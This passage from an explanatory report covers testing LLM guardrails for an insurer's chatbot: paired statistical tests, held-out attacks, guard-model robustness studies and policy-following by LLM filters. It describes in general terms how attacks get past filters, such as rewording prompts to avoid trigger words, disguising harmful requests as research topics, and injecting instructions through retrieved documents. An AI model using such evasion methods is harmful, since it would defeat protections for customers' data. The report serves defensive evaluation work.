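The most costly category needs the largest test because attacks in it so rarely succeed. At one minute per reply, judging 4,600 replies would take 77 hours, although software can recognise leaked customer records much faster. If that is still too many, the insurer could use stronger attacks, since detecting a fall in their success rate from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 tests of each configuration. But a filter that halves the success rate of strong attacks might reduce that of ordinary ones by more or less than half.

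#### Paired tests

Comparing two configurations takes fewer tests if both receive the same prompts. McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired results, uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If 12 prompts stopped getting past the guardrails after the change and 3 started to, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time if the change had no effect.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the sample size for paired tests, which gets smaller as the correlation between the two sets of results rises. On 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. The best case in the table assumes that the new filter stops some attacks and lets no new ones through. Testing a real change will probably take somewhat more prompts, if only because the chatbot's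 replies vary.

Kotawala also warns about a mistake in adjusting sample sizes for paired tests. Some calculators give the size of each group in an unpaired test. Multiplying that size by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives half the correct number with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala compared. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028.

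The insurer should also decide in advance which categories to compare. If it tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and no rate has changed, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a difference in any category would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This stricter threshold requires larger samples, so it makes sense to retest only the categories that the change should affect.

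### Testing on held-out attacks

A fair retest also needs held-out attacks, which nobody used to design or adjust the filter. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, trained its filter on one group of examples, chose the threshold on a separate group, and fixed that threshold before measuring the filter on a third.

The insurer could do the same with its attack prompts. It should keep all prompts from the same template in one group, because a filter adjusted to block some of them will probably block the others too.

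Rewording alone can cause a phrase filter to block far fewer attacks. Maiorano had a language model write 300 new versions of 60 attack templates that kept the intent but avoided the original trigger words. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for prompt injection and 25 for system prompt leakage. The usage limits worked as well as before because they don't depend on wording.

Filters based on language models can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's Granite Guardian filters was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

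The study shows that a filter's score on public prompts can be a poor guide to how it handles new attacks. Young suspects that some filters had seen the public prompts during training. This may be partly why they scored better on those prompts, but the new prompts could also have been harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research questions. The study doesn't show how much of the gap between the two scores comes from training on the public prompts.

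### Before-and-after evidence

#### New rules in a system prompt

Ghosh and colleagues published two before-and-after tests of Nvidia's research assistant. In the first, they added rules to the final stage's system prompt meant to stop attacks in retrieved documents from inserting links or other unrelated text into a report. Average risk scores fell by about half, but every type of attack they retested still fully succeeded at least once.

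The team ran 21 attacks of each type, five times each. The average score understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who could reuse any attack that still works. It also isn't a bypass rate, because the LLM judge could give half a point for partial success. If every attack went from fully to partly successful, the score would halve even though the guardrails fully blocked none of them.

The team chose these attack types because the assistant had been consistently vulnerable to them. Choosing this way can cause selection error, but with 105 runs for each type, chance probably explains little of the improvement. The rules targeted the same kinds of content that the retest tried to insert, so attacks with a different aim might not have become any harder. The team also didn't measure whether the new rules made the reports worse, for example by removing useful links. When people checked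 99 of the assistant's reports, the judge agreed with their scores 76.8% of the time.

The second, larger test used 2,200 requests for harmful content, 200 in each of 11 categories, which a language model had disguised as scientific research topics. With new prompt rules and a small filter model, the attack success rate fell from 24.0% to 3.7%. The drop is far larger than chance would explain, but the published figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the filter, so a company that could deploy only one wouldn't know which to choose.

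Some of the 3.7% may also be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes, these errors would make up about half of the remaining successes. The team reports that personal data and unauthorised advice were among the categories that might still need more protection. An insurer would want to know this before copying the design.

#### Longer policies for a filter

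When a general-purpose LLM acts as the filter, a company can reconfigure it by editing its written policy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well such filters follow policies they haven't seen before. The researchers, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each:

1. The first has about 16 separate rules.
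2. The second keeps those rules and adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 in total.
3. The third has about 33 rules of the same kinds but expresses them in invented terms that the filter has to learn from the policy.

The filter had to name every rule that the conversation broke, with no omissions or extras. The table shows how often two models did this, first when they read the whole policy at once and then when they judged one rule at a time:

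| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| In invented terms | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The first two rows are the closest to a before-and-after test, because they use the same conversations and the second policy extends the first. If a model's errors on different rules are independent, GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of rules correctly under both policies, and it scored much lower on the longer one because it had more chances to make a mistake. On the same assumption, the per-rule accuracy of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model that OpenAI designed for this kind of filtering, fell from about 94% to 87%.

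These percentages aren't block rates, because a filter that finds five of six broken rules fails this test but would still block the message. Naming the right rule matters more if the insurer handles some violations differently from others, for example by blocking a request for customer data but only flagging an insult. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on the task, so we don't know how well a trained reviewer would do.

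The errors do suggest what to check after an edit. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, although the rest of the conversation showed it shouldn't apply. If the insurer adds a rule that the chatbot may discuss a claim with a customer's authorised representative, the insurer should test messages that mention a representative without any authorisation, because those are the most likely to get through under the new rule. It should also repeat its tests of the old rules, since a longer policy can make the filter worse at applying them.

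GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B did considerably better when it judged one rule at a time, but a 29-rule policy then needs 29 judgments for each conversation. Someone also has to work out which exceptions and conditions go with each rule, as the researchers did for this test. The insurer could reserve this method for the few rules that protect customer data, where each missed attack costs $20,000.
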